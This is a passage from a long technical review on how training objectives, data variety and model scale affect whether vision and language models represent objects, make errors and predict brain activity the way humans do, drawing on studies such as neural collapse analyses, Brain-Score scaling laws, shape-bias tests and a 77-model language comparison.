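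The result holds when the training set has the same number of pictures in each category, training continues past the point of zero errors, and the vectors have at least C − 1 numbers, since otherwise there is no room for equal spacing. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) states the first and third conditions, and adds that standard training does not enforce collapse in practice. The result describes the last layer before the labels and the pictures used in training. A ResNet-18 in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) did not show the same collapse on test pictures.

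Collapse is also far from complete on difficult image collections. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the ratio of variation within categories to variation between them is about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for ImageNet.

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, followed several networks as they learned ImageNet. They counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right broad group, as defined by WordNet, a database of word meanings. The networks came close to their final accuracy on these groups within the first few passes through the data, sooner than on random groups of the same sizes, and learned fine distinctions later. At the end of training, relations between categories faded from the last layer as each category became a separate cluster. If this pattern is general, a classifier's similarities could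 be closest to human ones well before its accuracy peaks.

Even after collapse, a model's representations can retain differences between the training images that the labels ignore. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, into five arbitrary pairs, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for instance, shared one label. A ResNet-18 trained on the five labels collapsed into five clusters, so the labels had placed dogs next to aeroplanes. Inside each cluster, however, the two original categories remained slightly apart. The researchers recovered them with a clustering method that did not use the original labels, fitted a linear classifier to the result, and reached 93% accuracy on the ten original categories. The separation remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

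This experiment changed only the labels and kept the same pictures and architecture. The difference between dogs and aeroplanes could be recovered from the model's representations, but it contributed almost nothing to overall similarity. A linear probe could enlarge the difference, but the fitting penalises the large entries this would require.

Neural collapse is likely one of several causes of image classifiers' low scores. The larger vision transformers trained on ImageNet scored barely above chance on THINGS triplets without a probe, which is about what equal spacing would produce. The match is suggestive, but many of the 1,854 THINGS objects are not among the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the photographs are new to the network. Neural collapse gives no firm basis for predicting where the network will place such pictures. Collapse on ImageNet is also only partial, so it is best seen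 as a tendency of label training.

### What each objective rewards

In ordinary label prediction, all wrong answers are equally wrong. If a model is equally confident in both mistakes, the loss penalises it as much for calling a cat a dog as for calling it a lorry. Label smoothing directly rewards treating dog and lorry alike, since it gives every wrong label the same small probability. That fits the low zero-shot score Muttenthaler and colleagues found for it. Any similarity between cat and dog in a classifier has to come from the pictures. Furry animals with four legs share features, and a network can more easily give them similar vectors than very different ones.

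Konkle and Alvarez, in *Beyond category-supervision*, describe a contrastive self-supervised model, which learns to represent individual images without labels. If a and a′ are two altered views of one photograph, a common form of the contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(s(a, a′)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, b)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity between two vectors, the sum runs over a′ and all the other photographs b, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Taken literally, this loss pushes two different cats apart as firmly as a cat and a lorry. In practice a network has to recognise a photograph from a crop that may show only an ear and some fur, and another cat's ear and fur will produce a similar vector. One would expect similarities that follow appearance, with a cat near a dog, and a car not especially near a petrol pump. Konkle and Alvarez report that their model predicts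 the responses of the human visual system to objects, so category labels are not necessary for a fair match with the brain.

Caption matching uses much the same formula, with a caption in place of the second view, so the wording of the captions shapes the similarities. People write about cats and dogs in overlapping words ("pet", "asleep on the sofa"), so a text network gives their captions similar vectors, and the image network has to place the pictures near those vectors. The similarities should then reflect what things are and how they are used, as well as how they look. They should also reflect setting, because captions often mention where a thing is, and a boat and a lighthouse will appear together in many captions.

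Generative training rewards a model for assigning high probability to real images, or for filling in missing parts of them. The model must account for the whole picture, including the lawn behind the cat and the light falling on it, so background, colour and texture probably carry much more weight than they do for people. As *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex* explains, neighbouring pixels are so redundant that a network can predict them well without learning much that is useful for recognising objects. Newer methods therefore predict more abstract features of the missing region. However, an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin is improbable as a whole, so generative training may reward attention to overall shape in a way that label prediction does not.

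### Experiments that vary the objective

These expectations are hard to check with published models, because generative models and classifiers usually also differ in architecture, size and data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, removed these differences by using one network for both jobs. Their starting point is that the probability of a picture x together with a label y splits into two parts:

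log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first part is ordinary label prediction, also known as discriminative training. The second is generative, as it concerns how probable the picture is regardless of its label. The same output scores of the network define both. The researchers then trained the network to maximise

α · r · (generative part) + (1 − α) · (discriminative part)

where r rescales the generative part so that both push on the weights with similar strength. At α = 0 the network is a pure classifier, and at α = 1 it is purely generative. They trained it at eleven settings along this range, keeping architecture, size and data fixed, and compared the results with human behaviour on six tests.

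| What people did | Best α |
|---|---|
| Clicked on the parts of a photograph that help to identify the object | about 0.3 |
| Judged how glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Named objects in distorted photographs | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Named objects with the shape of one thing and the texture of another | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Judged which distorted patch looks more like the original | 0.6 |
| Labelled small, ambiguous pictures, with the spread of answers recorded | 0.8 |

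A mixture of generative and classification training came out best every time. The gloss result reverses an earlier comparison, in which an unsupervised generative model predicted human judgments better than a supervised ResNet. When the networks shared the same architecture, the pure classifier beat the purely generative network, and the even mixture beat both models from the earlier study. The generative model's original advantage probably came from differences in architecture.

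Part of the pattern follows from the design. A network at α = 1 never learns which pictures belong to which category, so it must do badly on any test that requires a category, as at least three of the six do. Chang Ortega and colleagues exclude this endpoint from one analysis of shape because its answers are unreliable. The preference for shape over texture rose steadily with α rather than peaking in the middle. The best mixtures reached nearly 70%, compared with about 96% for people. An intermediate setting counts as best on this test because the score also takes accuracy into account. The study shows more firmly that adding some generative training to a classifier makes it behave more like people on quite different tasks. The best amount ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, so no single objective is the most human-like, even within this family of networks.

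None of the six tests measures which objects a model groups together, so the mixtures might still place cat, dog and lorry at equal distances from one another. The available evidence on generative models in the odd-one-out task is less encouraging. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Linhardt et al. in which latent diffusion models, a type of image generator, matched human choices no better than standard ImageNet classifiers.

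In a much larger comparison, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) tested 64 published vision models on 23 image collections. For each collection, they scored how closely the image similarities in each pair of models matched. They then checked whether the pairs that matched most closely on one collection also did so on another. On average they did, with a correlation of 0.756 between collections.

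The training objective had the largest effect on how consistently the similarities between models carried over from one image collection to another. Similarities among self-supervised models carried over best, and those among supervised classifiers carried over worst. Image-text models were the most similar to one another. Architecture hardly mattered, and model size mattered less than the objective. The researchers suggest that training on labels or captions ties a model's representation to the categories in them, making it less predictable on images outside those categories, whereas self-supervised models have no such categories to overfit.

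Consistency between models is not direct evidence about people, since a group of models could agree on every collection about similarities that no human would report. The 64 models were also not a controlled series, so the effects of objective and data partly overlap. Only image-text models had the very largest training sets, none of them had trained on ImageNet, and every model trained on ImageNet-21K was supervised. The study also found that many pairs of models both classified ImageNet well although their similarities had little in common, like the two invented codes. This hardly occurred on collections restricted to one domain, such as flowers. Fewer arrangements seem to work for telling apart closely related things than for telling a cat from a lorry.

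### Quantity, variety and human choices in the data

Changes to a training set can affect a model's similarities in different ways. A million more photographs of the same four kinds of thing add quantity, but both codes above would still work, so the new photographs favour neither. Adding wolves, vans and several thousand other things adds variety. Relabelling the existing photographs as "animal" and "vehicle" would bring the model's representations of cats and dogs closer together without changing the number or variety of photographs.

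The evidence on variety in training data comes mainly from brain studies, which measure how well a model's vectors predict activity in the visual cortex. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) summarises Conwell et al. (2024) as finding that vastly different architectures can match the brain about equally well, and that the variety of a model's "visual diet" is the most consistent influence on the match. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* reports a similar pattern among networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, all trained to categorise pictures but from different collections. Those trained on the broad range of pictures in ImageNet or Places365, a collection of scenes, predicted brain responses better than one trained only on faces.

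The kind of pictures a model is trained on can matter more than the number. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* compares two architectures, each trained separately on four collections: about one million ImageNet photographs, 1.8 million pictures of places, 400 million captioned pictures and 3.5 billion pictures from Instagram. The networks trained on ImageNet, the smallest collection, predicted the responses of neurons best. The networks trained on captioned pictures also had a different objective, so their results don't isolate the effect of the data. The test also doesn't compare small and large samples from the same source, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from more pictures.

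The variety of the training data may affect a model's similarities by changing how strongly it represents individual features. *Representation Biases* describes evidence that networks represent some features more strongly than others for reasons unrelated to their importance, including how common a feature is in the training data. For example, a dataset with 120 breeds of dog and few tools gives a network many chances to learn about ears and muzzles. Its similarities will then distinguish between dogs more finely than between hammers, however accurately it labels both.

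The number of categories also matters for a geometric reason. Vectors of n numbers can represent at most n + 1 equally spaced points. Vectors of 1,000 numbers or more can therefore keep ImageNet's 1,000 categories equally spaced, but the roughly 30,000 categories used to train ViT-G/14 would need vectors many times longer than those in common use. With shorter vectors, some categories have to be closer together than others, and these will probably be the ones that look alike. This may be one reason the classifiers with the broadest label sets matched people better in the comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues, although that comparison did not isolate the effect of the number of categories.

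*BioCLIP 2* (2025) trained an image-text model on pictures of living things in 952,000 classes. Neural collapse did not occur, and differences between individuals of one species survived in directions at right angles to the differences between species. The paper gives two reasons. There are far too many classes to space equally in vectors of only 768 numbers, and the labels come from biological taxonomy, which already groups related species. The second reason is unrelated to scale, because taxonomists' decisions about which species belong together were part of the training data.

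Ordinary labels and captions also contain such decisions, though less visibly. People decide whether "dog" is one label or 120 and what a caption should mention, so a model trained on labels and captions learns partly from human concepts. If its similarities then resemble human ones, that is weaker evidence that any learner would form those concepts from the world alone. Such choices don't always have the effect their designers intend. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues reported in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* that EcoSet improved models of human vision. However, EcoSet lowered the match with THINGS judgments.

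A small change in what a network learns to emphasise can also shift its match with one part of the brain and leave another unaffected. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* took a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned one version with a bias towards animals and another with a bias towards objects. In the front part of the ventral temporal cortex, which is itself strongly biased towards animals, the correlation between the network's similarities and the brain's was 0.18 for the animal version, 0.11 for the object version and 0.08 for the original network, averaged over 16 participants. Further back in the same region, the two fine-tuned versions did not differ reliably. All of these correlations are low. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) likewise found that 14 convolutional networks failed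 to fully capture higher-level visual representations, whatever their architecture or training.

There is also strong evidence against attributing too much to objective and data. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training sets. The dimensions that best matched human brain activity were those that nearly all the networks shared. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. Different objectives and data may thus lead to the same few dimensions and differ mainly in what they add and how much weight each dimension receives. Those additions can hide the shared dimensions on a measure such as zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy, which counts every dimension in proportion to its size.

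## Image models: where more scale does bring human-like behaviour

Bigger image models are only slightly better, if at all, at picking the odd one out as people would. Other comparisons with people show a clearer benefit from scale. Some test whether a model misidentifies the same pictures as people do, and whether it recognises objects by shape or by texture. Others test how well a model's vectors predict brain activity. In the most informative studies, researchers trained the models themselves, changing size or data while keeping everything else as constant as they could.

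### Scaling curves for behaviour and for the visual system

For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks from scratch. These included ResNets, vision transformers and several other types, with one small ResNet trained at 22 extra widths, from a sixteenth to four times the original. They trained the networks on ImageNet or EcoSet, using either the full dataset or a subset with 1 to 300 photographs per category.

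The researchers scored the networks on Brain-Score, a set of tests that compare models with primates. For the behaviour test, they fitted a classifier to a network's vectors for 2,160 labelled pictures, used it to label 240 others, and correlated its pattern of confusions with people's. For the neural tests, they used recordings from four areas of the monkey visual system: V1, V2 and V4, which handle earlier stages of processing, and the inferotemporal cortex (IT). They fitted a linear regression to predict the recorded activity from the network's vectors on 90% of the images, then tested it on the other 10%. They rescaled all scores so that 1 is the highest possible.

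The fitted curves are

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

visual system: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

where S is the score and C is training compute in units of 10¹³ operations. Putting numbers into the formulas gives these scores:

| Training compute (operations) | Behaviour | Visual system |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10²³ | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The neural score has almost stopped rising by 10²¹ operations, while the behaviour score keeps going up. But the behaviour curve's exponent is only 0.06, so ten times the compute removes just 13% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, and halving the gap takes about 100,000 times the compute. The prediction of eventual perfect agreement is an extrapolation. With such a shallow curve, it is hard to tell a ceiling of 1 from a somewhat lower one, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not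 hold beyond the scales they tested. The compute in the bottom row of the table is well above what training on ImageNet normally takes.

To compare the returns on size and data, they fitted the shortfall L = 1 − S as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training examples seen, and the other letters are fitted constants. For the best score at a given compute budget, D should grow roughly as C^0.7 and N as C^0.3. With ten times the compute, that means about five times as many examples but only twice as many parameters. Enlarging the networks while training on the full datasets led towards an estimated ceiling of 0.44. Adding data led to 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet. EcoSet therefore did slightly better here, although it had lowered the match with THINGS judgments.

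The kind of picture also mattered. Networks trained on the scene collection Places365 scored below the trend for networks trained on general image collections, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped. ResNets predicted neural activity fairly well even before training, because their built-in structure suits images. Vision transformers needed much more data to catch up, but with enough data all the architectures reached similar levels.

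The benefit of compute was smallest for V1, grew through V2, V4 and IT, and was largest for behaviour. Self-supervised ResNets trained with SimCLR showed the same split between behaviour and neural activity, so category labels alone can't explain it. Behaviour scores closely followed accuracy on the training task, as would be expected if better predictors become more human-like. By contrast, ImageNet accuracy had almost no correlation with zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy.

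### Human brain recordings

A second controlled series used people instead of monkeys. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer from Meta, separately varying model size, amount of training and type of image. They compared the models with brain recordings from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where brain activity changes, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which shows when. The fMRI data came from eight people who each saw 10,000 scenes, and the MEG data came from four people who viewed 22,500 THINGS photographs. The main score is the correlation between actual brain responses and those that a fitted linear map predicts from the model's vectors.

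Four models of different sizes learned from the same 1.7 billion images for the same number of steps:

| Parameters | Correlation with fMRI responses |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Each increase in size raised the score by a small but statistically reliable amount. The gains shrank from 0.005 to 0.002, even though each model had roughly four times as many parameters as the one before. This looks a lot like the flattening in the monkey data. The scores are low partly because they average over many places in the brain. For a seven-billion-parameter model that Raugel and colleagues analysed separately, the average was about 0.09, but the best-predicted location reached 0.45.

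Training made a much bigger difference than size. The seven-billion-parameter model's average score was 0.03 before training and roughly tripled by the end. It reached half of its final score after about 2% of the training steps. The model's match to early visual areas reached its half-way point first. Its match to regions in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, took far longer, and these were also the regions where larger models had the clearest advantage. This order somewhat resembles human development, in that the regions the model matched last tend to be those that expand most between infancy and adulthood.

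To test whether the type of image matters, the researchers trained three 300-million-parameter models on 10 million images each: one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three got better at predicting brain activity as they trained, but the model trained on ordinary photographs scored highest, even in V1. A model can thus learn some of what it needs to match the brain from almost any natural image, but the rest is specific to the things people see. The study covers only one family of models with one training objective, so other families might benefit more or less from size.

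### When more accurate models predicted the brain less well

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite trend in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*. They tested 135 published networks on recordings from the IT cortex of two monkeys. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. Self-supervised training, extra data and the transformer architecture did not prevent this.

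During the recordings, the monkeys looked at different points of each picture, which gave a map of the parts that drove the neurons. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and cues that go with faces. In a highly accurate ResNet, however, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background. Backgrounds help to predict ImageNet labels, so a network can gain accuracy by relying on them while becoming less like the brain.

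Differences in the recordings could explain part of the conflict with the controlled studies. The neurons came from patches of cortex that respond selectively to faces, which are not an ImageNet category, and each monkey saw only 14 pictures. A model had to predict responses to a picture left out of the fitting, so features that depend on the background could easily fail to transfer. Such features are easier to discount when a regression is fitted to thousands of pictures. But the unusual face recordings can't be the full explanation, because Linsley and colleagues saw the same decline in three older sets of IT recordings from the Brain-Score website, including the set that Gokce and Schrimpf used for IT.

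The choice of models is probably more important. Gokce and Schrimpf trained theirs from scratch on two datasets of ordinary size. The 135 published networks include more accurate ones, whose developers used extra data and newer training methods. An earlier Brain-Score analysis, which Linsley and colleagues cite, found a correlation of 0.92 between models' ImageNet accuracy and how well they predicted IT, but a weaker relationship among the best models. Predictions of IT may therefore improve with accuracy at first, level off, and then get worse as developers adopt methods that raise accuracy in ways the brain doesn't share. Gokce and Schrimpf consider the 2023 result consistent with the saturation they found.

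The studies also scored networks differently. Linsley and colleagues chose each network's best layer for each recording, while Gokce and Schrimpf fixed the layer for each brain area using networks trained on a full dataset. The DINOv3 scores average over much of the human cortex, and each fMRI measurement combines the activity of many neurons. A larger model could score higher on that average by predicting prefrontal activity better, even if it predicted some IT neurons worse. Testing the DINOv3 series on the IT recordings would help distinguish between these explanations.

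Linsley and colleagues also avoided the decline by training six networks on ImageNet with an added penalty for relying on parts of a picture other than those people had marked as informative. The markings covered about 200,000 pictures. These networks predicted the IT neurons' responses better than any of the others, but still explained only 50–60% of the variation. Their architectures were ordinary, so the training signal seems to have been a bigger problem than the networks' structure.

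### Shape bias and error consistency

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues showed that ImageNet networks tend to go by texture. Given a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people answer "cat" and the networks usually answer "elephant". Shape bias measures this preference:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The formula ignores all other answers, so a model that labels most of the pictures wrongly can still get a high score.

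Error consistency measures whether a model and a person fail on the same pictures. Two good observers will agree on most pictures simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e), with e = p_h p_m + (1 − p_h)(1 − p_m)

Here o is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and p_h and p_m are the accuracies of the human and the model. If both are 80% accurate, e is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If o is 0.84, κ is then 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the human and the model fail on exactly the same pictures.

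Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues applied both measures to 52 models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They collected 85,120 responses from 90 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The pictures came in 17 sets, such as sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with noise or altered colours. The models' training sets ranged from one million to about one billion images, and training set size had the largest effect on how well the models handled these distortions. The best models were more accurate than people.

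Errors became more human-like on only some of the image sets. For sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting shape and texture, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency, and models with more training data did better on both. On the other 12 sets, more robust models showed no such gain in error consistency. Training on more data also did not guarantee human-like errors. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, was very accurate, but its errors matched human ones poorly, while the errors of CLIP, which was trained on 400 million, matched fairly well.

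In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and it became a prominent example of scale producing human-like vision. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, compare it with later results on the same pictures:

| | Accuracy | Shape bias | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
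| People | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| The same model, pictures blurred | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| ViT-22B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

ViT-22B comes close to the human level of shape bias, but its error consistency is slightly lower than that of OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a much smaller, openly available version of CLIP. Imagen, an image generator, does better on both measures. Other researchers had suggested that its generative training was responsible, but Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, without training it further, it overtook Imagen on error consistency and reached the human level of shape bias. The filter they then optimised for error consistency also mainly removed fine detail, and it raised the score only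 slightly more, to 0.38.

Wolff and colleagues connect this to the limits of human eyesight. The eye and the first stages of visual processing lose fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second, and the best blur roughly matches that loss. Much of the difference in errors may then be due to models receiving a sharper picture than people do, which has little to do with concepts. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) applied a related idea by imitating the development of human vision during training. This produced a stronger shape bias than adversarial training, which exposes a network to tiny changes designed to fool it.

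High accuracy also places a mathematical limit on error consistency. If a model is always right, p_m is 1, and both o and e equal p_h, so κ is 0. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible average κ on these pictures is 0.674, and that a model can reach it only with an accuracy of 67%. Models that outperform people necessarily lose some consistency with human errors, even if they process pictures in much the same way. A falling κ among very accurate models therefore does not by itself show that their concepts are becoming less human.

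### Judging what looks natural

*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) compared 25 image and video generators, ranging from 0.14 to 20 billion parameters, against people's judgments of how natural a picture looks. One task used faces with the eyes and mouth turned upside down, which looks grotesque when the face is upright but is hard to notice when the whole face is inverted. The other used computer-generated scenes with altered shadows, reflections or direction of light. People rated the original and altered pictures from 1 to 5.

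Generators learn by predicting clean images from noisy ones, or by a similar task, so their prediction error roughly indicates how improbable a picture is under the model. For each generator, Fukiage calculated how much each alteration raised this error and correlated the increase with the drop in human ratings. This correlation tended to be higher in larger models. Across the 25 generators, its strength correlated with the logarithm of parameter count at 0.63 for faces and 0.80 for the lighting scenes.

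| Type of picture | Correlation between size and agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Upright faces | 0.52 |
| Cast shadows | 0.65 |
| Direction of light | 0.61 |
| Surface reflections | −0.26 |

Reflections were the exception, because larger generators responded more strongly to altered reflections but did not agree better with people about which ones looked wrong. The human ratings were very reliable, so noise can't explain the result. People found even a slight mismatch in a reflection's colour clearly unnatural, while the generators' errors grew with the size of the mismatch. Larger models seem to have learned the relevant regularity without weighting it as heavily as people do.

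The generators were published models with different training data and methods, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of size. The study includes a better-controlled comparison within the JiT family, which was trained only on ImageNet. Larger JiT models agreed better with people about faces, and the largest reached a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings. Stable Diffusion 1.5, with fewer than a billion parameters, reached 0.83, close to the best of all 25 models, so size is evidently not the only way to get high agreement. Among 12 image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors rather than generating pictures, size was weakly related to agreement on faces (0.38) and essentially unrelated to agreement on lighting (−0.11). The benefit of scale may therefore depend on the training objective here too, although Fukiage had to score the encoders differently, by how far an alteration moved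 their vectors.

### Why shared errors don't imply shared similarities

Error consistency records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it counts as agreement when a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a model calls it a lorry. A stricter test looks at the direction of mistakes, such as whether observers mistake cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), people and modern networks differed on all four measures of this asymmetry.

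Two models can give the same wrong answers and still represent different similarities between categories. Of the two invented codes for cats, dogs, cars and lorries, the first puts every category at right angles to the others and the second puts cats near dogs. Suppose that a model using each code gives a blurred photograph of a cat the vector (1, 1.2, 0, 0). The first model scores it 2.24 for "cat" and 2.69 for "dog", and the second scores it 3.2 and 3.4, so both answer "dog". If they label every clear picture correctly, they make the same errors and have the same error consistency with any person. Yet the cosine between a clear cat and a clear dog is 0 in the first model and 0.8 in the second.

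In the blurring experiment, for example, OpenCLIP's error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.37 while its weights stayed the same, so the similarities it computes between clear photographs can't have changed.

Gokce and Schrimpf's behaviour test uses more information because it compares patterns of confusion. But its classifier is fitted to labelled pictures, so it can emphasise the features that separate categories and ignore the rest. Like the regressions onto brain activity, the test measures what can be recovered linearly from the model's representation, while zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy also depends on how much weight each feature has in that representation.

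That difference can't explain everything, since odd-one-out scores rose very little with size even when researchers fitted a linear probe. Another likely reason is that label training directly rewards recognition, but not learning the relations between categories that the odd-one-out task depends on.

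## Language models: size, width, training data and instruction tuning

Text records many of the relations that people use to sort objects. Writers use "cat" and "dog" in similar sentences and "lorry" in different ones, so training a model to predict the next word favours treating cats and dogs as alike more directly than training it to classify images does. Larger language models predict text better, and in a comparison of 77 open models that Studdiford and colleagues posted in October 2025 and later revised, they also matched people more closely. But the number of parameters no longer mattered once the researchers accounted for other properties.

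The models, which have up to 42 billion parameters, include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The 128 THINGS objects vary in familiarity, size, whether they are alive and whether people made them. The Procrustes R² compares the human map of these objects with a map fitted to each model's roughly 35,000 prompted answers. The best model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.492, so its map accounts for about half of the variation in the human map. A score near 0.1 may mean very little, because a rotation in 30 dimensions can partly line up two unrelated maps of 128 points.

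### Separate correlations and a joint regression

Studdiford and colleagues first correlated each property with R² individually, then entered all the properties into one regression with a separate baseline for each model family.

| Property | Correlation with R² on its own | Coefficient in the joint regression |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding width (length of the vectors) | 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Attention heads per layer | 0.52 | −0.045 |
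| Parameters | 0.45 | not significant |
| Layers | 0.41 | not significant |
| Width of the MLP, a network inside each layer | 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Context length (how much text fits in the input) | 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Training tokens | 0.33 | not significant |

On its own, parameter count accounted for about 20% of the variation in R² (0.45²), compared with 1% for ImageNet accuracy among image models. In the joint regression, which explained 78% of the variation, instruction tuning had the largest coefficient, 0.13, and training on images as well as text had a negative coefficient. When the researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love", instruction tuning again had a clear effect (coefficient 0.235).

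### Why parameter count and width are hard to separate

The null result for parameters sounds like evidence against scale, but it is partly a matter of arithmetic. A standard transformer is a stack of L layers that work on vectors of length d. The attention part of each layer has four matrices of d × d numbers. The MLP usually has an inner width of 4d, so its two matrices add another 8d². The total number of parameters is therefore roughly

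N ≈ L(4d² + 8d²) = 12Ld²

For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives 6.4 billion parameters. Doubling only the width gives 25.8 billion. The formula leaves out the table of word vectors, and designs vary, but its estimate is close for most language models.

The joint regression estimates what N adds when L, d and the width of the MLP are held fixed. Fixing L and d alone leaves little variation in N, and what remains reflects details such as vocabulary size. Someone who predicted room prices from length, width and floor area might likewise find that area added nothing, although larger rooms cost more.

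Studdiford and colleagues checked their predictors for overlap and found only low to intermediate levels. The parameter count, N, depends on depth multiplied by the square of width, which a linear regression on depth and width can't fully reproduce, so some independent variation in N remains. Low overlap makes the estimates more stable, but the coefficient for N still describes the effect of adding parameters without making the model wider or deeper, which developers rarely do.

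The number of attention heads presents the same difficulty. Models with more heads match people better, but the coefficient for head count in the joint regression is negative. In most transformers, the heads split the model's width, so adding heads at a fixed width makes each one smaller. The negative coefficient is therefore no reason to expect a larger model with more heads to match people less well.

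Width is a form of scale, because widening a model adds parameters. The result is better read as a hint about where to add them. By the formula, a model with 8 layers and a width of 8,192 has as many parameters as one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. If width matters and depth doesn't, the wider model should match people better. The researchers didn't train such a pair, and they say their evidence is only correlational.

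There is less evidence on training data. The correlation with the number of training tokens disappeared in the joint regression, and the researchers could not test the effect of dataset composition because developers publish too little about it. In one model, AMD's Instella 3B, R² rose from 0.106 after the first stage of pretraining to 0.241 after the second, with no change in size.

### What instruction tuning changes

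The full ranking by Studdiford and colleagues includes many models in both a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.143 | 0.460 |
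| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.363 | 0.492 |

Among the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, R² rises steeply between 270 million and 4 billion parameters and then barely changes, although the largest model is nearly seven times the size of the 4-billion one. The base versions stay near the bottom at every size. Size may therefore matter mainly until a model is large enough to benefit from instruction tuning. The older FLAN-T5 models, which are also instruction-tuned, improve more gradually, from 0.111 for the smallest to 0.302 for the largest. T5-11B, which is about the same size as the largest FLAN-T5 model but is not instruction-tuned, scores 0.095.

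A few developers publish their models at several stages of this further training. The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 0.299. It reached 0.392 after training on example answers, 0.406 after training on which of two answers people prefer, and 0.414 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The 7-billion version rose from 0.179 to 0.357 over the first two steps but fell to 0.241 after the third. (The study also lists stages for Llama 3.1 8B, but the "base" score there is identical to the one its ranking gives for Tulu 3, a version that had already gone through such training.)

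Gains this large from a relatively short phase of training could mean that tuning reorganises a model's concepts, or that a base model already has much of the structure but can't express it in answers to questions. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question about a badger with another question instead of answering. If its answers are partly random, the map fitted to them won't resemble the human one, whatever the model represents internally.

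### Benchmarks, GPT-5.4 and FastText

Alignment correlates much more strongly with benchmark scores among these language models than among image classifiers. Studdiford and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 with BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult language tasks, and 0.71 with MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The correlation with MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, is only 0.36. More capable language models therefore give more human-like similarity judgments, and broad knowledge seems to matter more than reasoning.

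However, alignment correlates almost as strongly with IFEval (0.68), which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. Some base models also score well on BIG-Bench Hard but poorly on alignment. Part of the trend with capability could therefore come from the ability to follow instructions, which instruction tuning teaches.

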